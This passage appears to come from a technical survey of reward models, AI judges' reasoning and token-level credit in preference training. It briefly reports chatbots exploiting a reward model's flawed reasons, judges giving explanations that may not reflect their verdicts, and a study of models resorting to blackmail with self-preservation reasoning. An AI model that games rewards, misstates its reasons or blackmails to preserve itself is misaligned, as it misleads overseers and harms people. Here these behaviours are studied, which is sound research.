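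For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then altered only the reward model's input, by removing the question, cutting the first or last half of each solution's steps, or pairing the solutions with a different question. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems. The first reward model chose from 16 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and the other two chose from eight solutions by a small general model.

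| What the reward model saw | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama-based, scores the outcome | Llama-based, scores each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
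| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the question eliminated about a fifth of the benefit of choosing with the Skywork model (0.4 of 2.1 points), though Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little. The two Llama-based models lost 29% and 23% of their benefit. For the model that scores outcomes, removing the question did as much damage as removing the first half of the steps.

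The last row is also evidence that reward models use the question. The wrong question eliminated the whole benefit of the Llama-based models, whereas if they ignored the question, a wrong one would do no more harm than a missing one. A perfect judge would do much the same, because a solution to one problem is not a correct answer to another, so the judge would reject every candidate and have to pick at random. The Skywork model kept about half of its benefit with the wrong question, so it seems to rely more on how good a solution looks on its own.

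A missing question may do little harm because the solution repeats most of it. Someone who reads "60 kilometres in 2 hours is 30 kilometres per hour" can check the arithmetic and guess the question. Deletion therefore misses the influence of content that is repeated elsewhere, as it did with the two friendly phrases.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones and left the solution unchanged. They report the score changes as distributions, without averages. The changes were generally larger than those from removing the question or swapping it for another, and were largest for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper treats this as further evidence that reward models check for consistency and don't understand the problem.

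Whether such sensitivity is a fault depends on which number changes. Suppose a train with 200 passengers travels 120 kilometres in two hours, and the solution gives its speed as 60 kilometres per hour. If the distance in the question becomes 150, the solution is wrong and its score should fall sharply. The solution is still correct if the number of passengers becomes 250, so its score should stay the same. Random replacement mixes the two cases. The study also measures only the size of each change in score, not its direction, so a justified fall counts the same as an unjustified rise.

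Sensitivity to numbers is probably good in most cases. Readers object to a wrong date or price, and researchers had criticised the translation metric COMET for being too insensitive to wrong numbers. A fairer test of understanding would change a number in both the question and the solution, then update every step to match. The altered solution would be just as correct, so a reward model that evaluates the reasoning should give it nearly the same score.

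The effect of cutting the steps is harder to interpret. When only the final answer remained, scores changed more than after any other cut, especially on the more difficult problems. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models depend on familiar patterns of reasoning. But removing the steps also removes evidence about whether the answer is correct, and incomplete solutions may be unlike anything in the training data.

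### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons before naming the better answer, so researchers can also compare those reasons with the ones people give. In one case from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the comparison of AI judges' reasons described earlier, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred the second answer, partly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the character limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose the second answer. Of the experts' four reasons, o3 gave three and o3-mini gave none, instead praising the answer's emoji and layout.

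Training can widen this gap. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a judge to imitate worked examples that list the differences between two answers, mark each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and then reach a verdict. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning under several reward schemes and tested the resulting judges on pairs from HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences. All figures are in per cent.

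| Training | Correct verdicts | Reference reasons recovered | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| Imitation of examples | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| Then reward for verdict and reasons, added | 75.8 | 71.4 | 9.8 |
| Then reward for verdict and reasons, multiplied | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

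Rewarding the judge only for its verdict barely changed its accuracy, but it gave far fewer of the reference reasons and reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons twice as often. On RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more appealing style, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. This suggests that the judge had learned to rely on surface cues, which usually predict the preferred answer but fail when style doesn't match quality.

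*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found a similar decline. After the judge was trained on verdicts alone, its match with people's reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, where 1 is a complete match. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

The decline isn't universal, however. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on verdicts alone. On HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for the 14-billion-parameter judge but stayed about the same for the 8-billion-parameter one (45.8% before training and 44.6% after).

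### Rewarding the reasons

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to pay for a correct verdict only to the extent that the reasons are right:

$$R=R_{\text{out}}\times R_{\text{align}},\qquad R_{\text{align}}=\frac1K\sum_{(i,j)\in\sigma^*}s_{ij}$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $K$ is the number of reference reasons, and $s_{ij}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the judge's point $i$ matches reference reason $j$. The sum runs over the best set of pairs $\sigma^*$, in which each point and each reason appears at most once. If there are four reference reasons and the judge fully matches one and half-matches two others, the reward is 0.5 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, since the reasons count only when the verdict is correct.

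The one-to-one rule prevents a single vague remark from matching every reference reason. Another rule counts only as many of the judge's points as there are reference reasons. Without this limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, presumably because a longer list had more chances to match.

The full method did best on all three measures in the table, with 76.1% accuracy on RM-Bench. Summing the two rewards worked less well because the judge could still receive some reward for plausible comments after choosing the wrong answer.

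The reference reasons that Chen and colleagues call human evidence were produced in this form by another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, for pairs on which the annotators agreed. The format treats length, style and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the user asked for them or the content is otherwise identical. If people chose a recipe because its numbered list was easy to follow, the reference might well leave that reason out, and a judge that chose the same recipe for the same reason would be counted as right for the wrong reason. The figures therefore measure agreement with a particular view of what ought to matter, which may exclude part of what people like.

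*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses reasons that come more directly from people. GPT-5 split human explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points, and annotators wrote the points themselves for 207 creative-writing pairs. Training with a reward for both verdicts and reasons raised the match with these human reasons from 0.25 to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing. The training data also came from HelpSteer3, so much of the first gain may be specific to that dataset and how its annotators explain themselves.

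In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, only 5.6% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts had the wrong reasons, the lowest share of any model. Some of that lead may be because it was graded against its own style of explanation.

Better reasons may still make a reward model safer to train with. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%. The first gave the wrong reasons for 40% of its correct judgments, and the second for 59%. Training the same chatbot with either model raised its rewards, but its test results improved with the first and collapsed with the second. This fits the idea that a chatbot learns to exploit a reward model's bad reasons, though the two models could differ in many other ways.

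### Whether the stated reasons cause the verdict

A judge's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. For example, it could favour an answer for its length but give better-sounding reasons. The rise in one-sided praise after training on verdicts is consistent with this, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* suggests that its judge often picked a winner before writing its reasons. When training rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them, so good reasons don't guarantee that the verdict follows from them.

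When Chen and colleagues prepared the training examples, they gave the model that wrote the criteria the list of differences but not the answers, so it couldn't shape the criteria to favour one answer. The trained judge, however, has both answers from the start, and nothing in the design stops it from choosing one before it writes the first difference. Its higher recall shows that it names more of the reference reasons. This measures how plausible its explanations are, but testing whether they are faithful would require changing the answers.

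He and colleagues tested explanations for FsfairX this way, and the same test would suit generative judges. In the advertising example, a researcher could delete the emoji that o3-mini listed as a strength and see whether it still chose the same answer, then add the missing product name to the other answer and run the comparison again. If deleting the emoji changed the verdict and adding the name didn't, o3-mini's stated reasons would be faithful but its judgement poor. If neither edit changed the verdict, the stated reasons would not explain it, and replacing other tokens one at a time could help to find the cause.

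## Token-level credit in preference training

A reward model scores a whole answer, but training changes the probability of each token in it. Some training methods therefore calculate how much credit or blame each token deserves. If the credit went to words people like and the blame to words they dislike, developers could learn people's tastes without asking anyone to mark passages.

### The implicit token reward

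DPO already produces such values. Since an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, DPO's log-ratio for the answer splits into one term per token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_t,\qquad \hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The implicit token reward $\hat r_t$ is positive if training made the token more probable at that point and negative if it made the token less probable.

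Suppose the answer is again "Great question The wall fell in 1987", with $\beta$ at 0.1. After "in", the reference model gives "1987" a probability of 20% and the trained model gives it 5%, so the implicit reward of "1987" is 0.1 × log(0.05/0.20), or −0.139. If training raised "Great" from 10% to 30%, its implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.30/0.10), or +0.110. If no other probabilities changed, the total for the answer is −0.029. The reward for the compliment offsets most of the penalty for the false date, so the total doesn't show how much training changed the probability of each word.

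### One total, many splits

People's choices between answers tell DPO only about the totals. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show why many different token rewards can fit the same choices. Give every unfinished text $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and change each token's reward to

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text before the token and $s_{t+1}$ is the text including it. When you add up the new rewards, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only those of the prompt and the finished answer remain. Both answers share the prompt, and finished answers have a potential of zero. The difference between their totals therefore stays the same.

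For example, suppose that "1987" has a reward of −1 and every other token has zero. If the text that ends with "fell in" is given a potential of −0.8 and all other texts zero, the reward for "in" becomes −0.8 and the reward for "1987" becomes −0.2. If "1989" followed instead, its reward would be +0.8, which cancels the −0.8 for "in". Both sets of rewards predict the same choices between answers, but the largest penalty moves from "1987" to "in".

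DPO doesn't pick its split at random. If training reaches its best solution, Rafailov and colleagues show that

$$\hat r_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V$ measures the prospects of an unfinished text, taking into account how probable each continuation is under the reference model. This makes the implicit reward an advantage, the term in reinforcement learning for how much better or worse a choice is than what was expected at that point.

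An advantage can differ from a reader's opinion of the same word. Suppose again that "1987" has a reward of −1 and "1989" has a reward of zero, that the answer ends with the date, and that the reference model gives each date a 50% chance. If $\beta$ is 1, the value before the date is log(0.5 + 0.5 × e⁻¹), or −0.38. The implicit reward is therefore −0.62 for "1987" and +0.38 for "1989", which is positive only because a worse date was possible.

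If the reference model wrote "1987" 99.9% of the time, the value before the date would already be almost −1, and the implicit reward of "1987" would be about −0.002. A reader would object to the date just as much, so an attribution based on these implicit rewards could miss the errors the model makes most consistently, even after perfect training.

Zero isn't a neutral point on this scale either. Averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, the implicit reward can't be positive, and it is negative whenever the two models differ. In the 50% example, the average is (0.38 − 0.62)/2, or −0.12. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, which leads the values of those answers to fall during DPO. Rafailov and colleagues observed this fall in both preferred and rejected answers, while the gap between their values grew. So a negative value for a word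 in a preferred answer doesn't mean that people disliked it.

Advantages may still be close to how people judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes an argument that people judge behaviour by how far each decision falls short of the best one available, rather than by adding up rewards. If readers do this with text, an advantage is a better model of their judgement than a plain reward. But comparisons between whole answers don't guarantee that the advantage is learned accurately.

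### An example in which DPO finds the errors

The best evidence for a match is an example from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained a small Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000, was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job, and wanted to know whether to negotiate. The researchers changed a correct summary to describe an offer of 250,000 for a management position, then calculated the implicit reward of every token in both versions.

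The values changed most for the false salary and the false job level, and little for the other tokens. The model also detected the second error even though the text before it already contained the first. Nobody had told the model which words were wrong, so it must have learned to locate such errors from comparisons between whole summaries.

However, Rafailov and colleagues call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. They wrote the errors themselves, so the example doesn't involve words that readers had marked. The errors are also surprising words, and surprise alone might produce unusual values. A useful control would replace a word with an equally surprising but correct one and check whether its value also stands out.

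### Differences that DPO can miss

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO often underemphasizes the words that separate a good answer from a bad one. One explanation they give is that DPO weights all tokens equally. Their more convincing explanation is that the two answers in a pair usually come from separate attempts, so they differ in many ways unrelated to why one was better.

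They address this by having GPT-4 edit the rejected answer only where it is worse, using the preferred answer as a guide. They compare the edited answer with the original and give extra weight to the tokens that differ:

$$\lambda_t=1+\min\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\ \delta\right)$$

All other tokens keep a weight of 1. With the cap $\delta$ at 3, a changed token gets a weight of 3 if the model gives it a 50% probability, and 4 if the probability is 25% or lower. The method, DPO-BMC, outperformed ordinary DPO on question answering, mathematics and following instructions.

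Jiang and colleagues found that the model usually gave the first token of a bad passage a low probability and the following ones higher probabilities, since they fit what had just been written. The first token therefore gets the most extra weight, whereas a reader who dislikes the passage would probably mark all of it. GPT-4 decided which words to change, so the method's success doesn't show that people would have picked the same ones.

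Training can even make words more likely when they appear in neither answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raises the probability of "Yes". Someone who inferred people's preferences from the largest increases would conclude that they preferred "Yes", when the preferred answer in the training data was "No".

### Credit that shifts during training

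In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) examined whether a token's importance stays the same throughout training. They trained a small Qwen model with DPO and, at 15 points during training, ranked tokens by the size of their implicit rewards. Of the tokens in the top fifth early on, 56% were still there at the end.

The paper's own method, Se-DPO, uses the implicit rewards to learn a credit for each token. In a separate run with this method, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit early in training were still there at the end. Chance alone would give 20%, so the early credit predicted the final credit only a little better than chance.

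This instability limits how well the early and final rankings can both match a fixed set of human marks. If people marked exactly a fifth of the tokens, the 33.6% overlap means the two rankings' Recall at K could average at most (1 + 0.336)/2, or 0.67. One of them could still match well, presumably the final one, because all implicit rewards start at zero and the early ones are noisy.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that early noise also explains why earlier work found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. They point out that the credit ranking gradually stabilises, and that its correlation with the final ranking rises from 0.493 to 1. But the last of the 15 points has to be 1 because it compares the final ranking with itself. A ranking can also settle because training slows down, without becoming more accurate. Agreement with people's marks at each point would be better evidence.

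The formula behind the method is designed to reduce noise. Zhao and colleagues treat each implicit reward as a true reward $r_t^*$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma_t^2$. They ask which credits $c_t$ make the comparison between two answers least noisy without weakening the signal, and find

$$c_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

If two tokens have equally large rewards but one has four times the error variance, that token gets a quarter as much credit as the other. In practice, the true reward and its error variance are unknown, so a small neural network sets the credit from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The credit is never negative and doesn't depend on the reward's sign, so by itself it can't show whether people would like or dislike a token.

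The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. *TGDPO* (2025) also uses DPO's implicit rewards to guide training, but takes them from a model trained beforehand. "Frozen credit" is a version of Se-DPO that calculates the credit once, early in training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of wins against a fixed opponent, and MT-Bench scores are average ratings out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
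|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Frozen credit | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval were 21% longer than DPO's, but it still led after scores were adjusted for length. The drop on MT-Bench is harder to dismiss. With training data from another reward model, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing, role play, science and the humanities, but only 3.9 for mathematics, 4.5 for reasoning and 4.6 for coding. Zhao and colleagues don't give DPO's scores by subject, so it is unclear which subjects account for the drop.

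They take the weak result for frozen credit as evidence that credit must keep changing. But they froze it after about 4% of training, when the implicit rewards were probably at their noisiest. Freezing the credit from a finished run would be a fairer test. In all of these experiments, reward models chose the preferred answers, so even a perfect match with the training data wouldn't show what people prefer.

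### The causal effect of a token

Pan, Mordig and Schölkopf (2024), in *Estimating Effects of Tokens in Preference Learning*, estimated token effects from human choices, using the HH-RLHF dataset. They treat a comparison as a game between two players. They then extend a method called Direct Advantage Estimation to this game to estimate how each token affects the outcome. In simplified form, with the competing answer held fixed, the effect of a token is

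$$A(s_t,y_t)=P(\text{win}\mid s_t,y_t)-P(\text{win}\mid s_t)$$

The first term is the answer's chance of winning once the token is in place. The second is its chance before that, averaged over all the tokens that could come next. Suppose "The wall fell in" has a 60% chance of winning. The model continues with "1987" 40% of the time, which lowers the chance to 45%, and with "1989" 60% of the time, which raises it to 70%. The effects are −15 and +10 percentage points. Their average, weighted by how often each date occurs, is zero, as it always is for advantages.

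These effects have a direction and a clear unit, unlike the credit in Se-DPO. But each effect includes everything the token leads to. If "1987" usually introduces a paragraph of false history, its effect includes the damage from that paragraph, even if readers wouldn't have minded the date alone. The effects also depend on which model writes the continuations, because a different model might recover from the error.

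The estimates can be read as causal only if nothing outside the text influences both the choice of token and the rater's verdict. The data must also vary enough to compare alternatives. A dataset of answer pairs doesn't show what raters would have chosen if one word had been different, so the method has to learn this from other prompts. It might have to estimate the effect of a false date in one answer from false dates in others.

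HH-RLHF poses a further problem because its raters judged one set of conversations for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the original data contain no helpfulness judgements for the harmlessness conversations, or vice versa. "Sorry" may be common in good refusals, but we can't tell from these data how raters focused on helpfulness would have reacted to the same refusals. The paper uses an extended version of the data that includes these missing judgements.

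In their abstract, Pan and colleagues say that their method can estimate the effects of individual tokens, but they don't mention checking those estimates against people's judgements. Researchers could do this by asking new raters to compare versions with different tokens. The model would have to write the rest of each version from the changed token onward, because the estimates include the effects of the text that follows.

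### Spreading one score over an answer

Reinforcement learning with a reward model raises the same problem of credit. In the usual setup, the whole score arrives at the last token. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) shows what follows if the training algorithm has only a poor estimate of an unfinished answer's prospects. Each token's advantage is then roughly

$$A_t\approx\gamma^{\,T-t}R(y)$$

where $R(y)$ is the answer's score and $\gamma$ is a discount close to 1. With a score of 2, every token gets about +2, including "1987". The update pushes almost all tokens in the same direction, so a few patterns with a large effect on the reward model can dominate training and encourage the chatbot to exploit them.

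S2T-RLHF divides credit first among sentences and then among the tokens within each sentence. For example, if an answer scores 2, a sentence gets 75% of the credit, and a token gets 40% of that sentence's share, the token receives 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.6. An error in a sentence's share affects the credit of every token in it, even if the second step works well.

SCAR, a method from Cao and colleagues, rewards each token or phrase with its Shapley value, so the answer's total reward doesn't change. Zhang argues that this makes learning more robust and efficient than a single reward at the end. This claim about training could be true even if the reward model gives high scores to phrases that readers dislike.

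Wu and colleagues use the gradient estimate of each token's influence $I_i$ to adjust the reward $R_s$ that a reward model gives a step of reasoning:

$$R_i=R_s+\eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j|I_j|}\,R_s$$

With $\eta$ at 0.5 and a step reward of 1, a token with 20% of the step's total influence gets a reward of 1.1, while one with 1% gets 1.005. Most of the reward is the same for every token in the step. The method adds this reward to the usual one for a correct final answer. The table shows how each part affected the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics tests.

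| Reward used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0 |
| Plus an equal reward for every token in a step | 50.6 |
| Plus token rewards that use the direction of influence | 52.6 |
| Plus token rewards that use only its size | 53.8 |

Spreading the reward within steps therefore accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained. The choice of reward model mattered about as much, since accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% across three reward models. In a separate comparison on mathematics and code, the method averaged 40.7%, and training on outcomes alone averaged 33.5%. Two earlier methods that derive token rewards from log-probability ratios, much as DPO does, reached 36.0% and 38.4%.

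### Better training without human agreement

Token rewards can improve training by reducing noise, so a method that trains better models has not necessarily found the words that matter to people. Suppose an answer's opening and its date each add or subtract one point, independently and with equal chance. With a single reward at the end, an answer with the correct date scores 2 or 0, depending on the opening. The correct date is worth one point on average, but the training algorithm needs many answers to estimate this. If the date has its own reward, a correct date gets +1 every time.

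This works even if the reward model rewards things people dislike. If it gives a point for a compliment that readers find annoying, separate rewards still keep that point from adding noise to what the chatbot learns about the date. But the chatbot also learns more quickly to give compliments. Its score would rise faster even though people dislike one of its most rewarded phrases.

The result on potentials further weakens the inference. Rewards that penalize "in" and rewards that penalize "1987" can have the same best solution, so reaching it is no evidence of which word people would blame. Training may be faster with one reward than the other, but the faster one need not match human judgement either.

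Successful methods also assign credit by different rules, which can't all pick out the same words. DPO-BMC gives changed tokens more weight when the model assigns them low probability. The formula behind Se-DPO gives tokens less credit where the reference model is uncertain, and improbable tokens are common there. Both methods improved on DPO in their own tests, though they used different data and Se-DPO's network can depart from the formula. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use attention instead, while *ConfPO* (2025) trains only on tokens selected by the model's confidence, on the grounds that training on all tokens adds noise.

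The better-performing version of Wu and colleagues' method gives extra reward to a token that had a large influence on a correct step's score, even if the token lowered that score. Wu and colleagues suggest that the version that accounts for whether a token raised or lowered the score did worse because its positive and negative rewards were unbalanced.

To test how much the location of the credit matters, researchers could train one model with the calculated credit and another with the same values randomly shuffled among the tokens of each answer. If both improved equally, the gain wouldn't depend on finding the right words. If only the model trained with the calculated credit improved, the location would matter for training, but researchers would still need to compare the credit with people's marks.

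## Tokens that steer the rest of an answer

Replacing a token in a finished answer leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but a language model would often have continued differently after the new token. To measure a token's influence on later text, a researcher has to let the model write the rest again.

### Replacing a token and sampling what follows

Bigelow and colleagues did this in their study of forking tokens, with 30 examples from each of seven tasks. At every position in GPT-3.5's original answer, they tried up to ten tokens that the model considered at least 5% probable and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second language model then extracted the final answer from every continuation. The influence of swapping token $w$ for $w'$ at position $t$ is the distance between the two sets of outcomes:

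$$D_t(w,w')=\sqrt{\sum_k\big(o_{t,w}(k)-o_{t,w'}(k)\big)^2}$$

Here $o_{t,w}(k)$ is the share of continuations from $w$ that end in outcome $k$, weighted by the probability of each continuation.

Someone asks a chatbot whether to rent or buy a flat, and the answer begins "Renting is cheaper now." If the next word is "However", 80% of continuations recommend buying and the rest recommend renting, but if it is "So", 20% recommend buying. The influence of swapping one word for the other is the distance between these two sets of probabilities, √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85. If "But" leads to buying 78% of the time, swapping it for "However" has an influence of 0.03. Bigelow and colleagues counted distances above 0.6, which with two outcomes means a shift of more than 42 percentage points.

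One question involved an actress born on a certain date. The most common answer among the continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. A statistical test detected at least one such abrupt shift in 27% to 43% of answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, but in only 7% of stories.

Story writing is the closest of these tasks to ordinary chatbot use, but the 7% is weak evidence of how often a token changes what readers enjoy. Each story had to end with one of two given sentences, and the test compared only these endings. Two stories with the same ending could differ greatly in tone or quality. A test of open-ended text has to compare whatever readers care about.

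The method is also noisy and needs a lot of compute. With 30 equally weighted continuations, an estimate of a true 50% share has a standard error of nine points, so two tokens with identical effects can easily appear to differ by 13 points. Even at this sample size, analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

The replacement should be text the model might have written itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences of a model's written reasoning and found that edits from outside the model had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model had resampled. They also counted how many resamples it took to eliminate a sentence's content, because a model can write the same thing again later. In tests where models could resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did, although a reader might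 well take such a sentence as the motive.

### Entropy at certain and uncertain positions

Many researchers avoid the cost of sampling by using entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_j p_{t,j}\log p_{t,j}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. Suppose that after "The Berlin", the model gives "Wall" a probability of 99.9% and one other token 0.1%. The entropy is −(0.999 log 0.999 + 0.001 log 0.001), or 0.008. After "Renting is cheaper now.", the model might give "However" 40%, "So" 30%, "The" 20% and "But" 10%, for an entropy of 1.28. Entropy is a property of the position, so it is the same whichever of the four words the model writes.

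Entropy limits how much a position can matter to the answers a model normally writes. If $W_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $O$ is the outcome, then for a given beginning,

$$I(W_t;O)\le H_t$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A position with almost no entropy therefore can't explain much of the variation between answers. But a high-entropy position may not explain any either. If a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large", the entropy is 0.69, yet the choice may have no effect on what follows.

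A token can also have a large effect where the model is fairly certain. If the model gives "1989" a 95% probability and "1987" 5% as the year the Berlin Wall fell, the entropy is only 0.20. Replacing "1989" with "1987" would make the answer wrong, but entropy mostly doesn't reflect this effect because the model would rarely choose "1987" itself.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how well entropy identifies tokens that change a solution's result when replaced. In 500 solutions by a small Qwen model, they replaced each token with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution, and checked whether the final answer changed from right to wrong or vice versa. They then ranked the tokens by entropy and by two measures of how strongly the final answer depended on each token,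 one using masking and the other gradients. Both measures found substantially more of the tokens that had changed the result than entropy did at every cut-off. The test used only one continuation per replacement, so it could miss tokens that only changed the probability of a correct answer.

Entropy was still somewhat useful for training. The model averaged 51.3 on mathematics tests with ordinary GRPO and 51.1 with random token weights. It averaged 52.5 with weights based on entropy and 53.7 with weights based on masking.

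### Training on high-entropy tokens

The best-known evidence that high-entropy tokens matter comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025). They first measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning by Qwen3-8B. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, roughly the value for an even choice between two words. Among frequent tokens, "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropies, while word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest.

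The researchers then trained two versions of each of three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. One version learned from every token, and the other learned only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, including AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and ran each model 16 times per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average answer length in tokens.

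| Base model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Length, all tokens | Length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 25.42 | 26.25 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 38.13 | 42.92 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 45.63 | 56.67 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

Ignoring the low-entropy 80% of tokens during training did no harm on average and helped the two larger models. Training the 8B model on only those tokens gave much worse results. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that learning from uncertain positions encourages a model to explore different lines of reasoning.

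About three quarters of the 32B model's gain came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, and on MATH500, a larger set, it gained only half a point. The answers also became longer, so extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement, though probably not all of it, since the 32B model gained most even though the 14B model's answers lengthened most.

The reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody judged whether the solutions were clear or pleasant to read, so the results can't show that people prefer particular high-entropy words. The reward also had little effect on where these tokens appeared. After training, 87% of the positions in the 14B model's top fifth for entropy were also in the base model's top fifth.

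Wang, Yu and colleagues use the name "forking tokens" for high-entropy tokens, which occur where the model is uncertain what to write next. They varied how randomly the model chose at these positions and found that reducing the randomness there hurt accuracy more than reducing it elsewhere. This suggests that variety at these positions is useful as a whole. They didn't replace the tokens one at a time, so the result doesn't identify which of them change the outcome.

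### Planning tokens

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) selected tokens by their role in the reasoning. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. The resulting phrases include "let's try a different approach" and "but the problem mentions that". They classified every token in these phrases as a planning token and all other tokens as execution tokens.

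Most planning tokens were in the top 30% for entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others reflected different ways to phrase a sentence or write out a calculation. If planning tokens are the ones that steer a solution, most tokens selected for high entropy don't steer it.

Entropy can still help find planning tokens despite these percentages, because planning tokens are rare. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, of which 300 have high entropy, 40 serve planning, and 24 do both. Then 60% of planning tokens have high entropy, but only 8% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. Even so, planning tokens are about 3.5 times as common among high-entropy tokens as among the rest. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the list of phrases is incomplete, so the true share may be higher than they measured.

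Giving planning tokens more credit also improved training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on six mathematics tests averaged 4.1 points higher than with GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain was only about half a point, and two of the six scores fell. The method multiplies a planning token's credit by 1.2 in a successful answer but its penalty by only 0.8 in an unsuccessful one. A phrase equally common in both therefore still gains credit, which encourages planning in general, whether or not that phrase led to the right answer.

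Planning language doesn't prove influence either, because a model can write "let's try a different approach" and then repeat the same calculation. To find out whether the phrase steered the solution, a researcher would have to replace it and sample new continuations.

### Following attention to the answer

Another method traces how information might pass through a chain of tokens on its way to the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, treat attention as a network of routes. For an earlier token $i$ and a later token $k$, the weight $W_{ik}$ is the attention that $k$ pays to $i$, averaged over heads and the model's middle layers. Their method, FlowTracer, first calculates how much of each token's influence can reach the answer, then rescales the routes:

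$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

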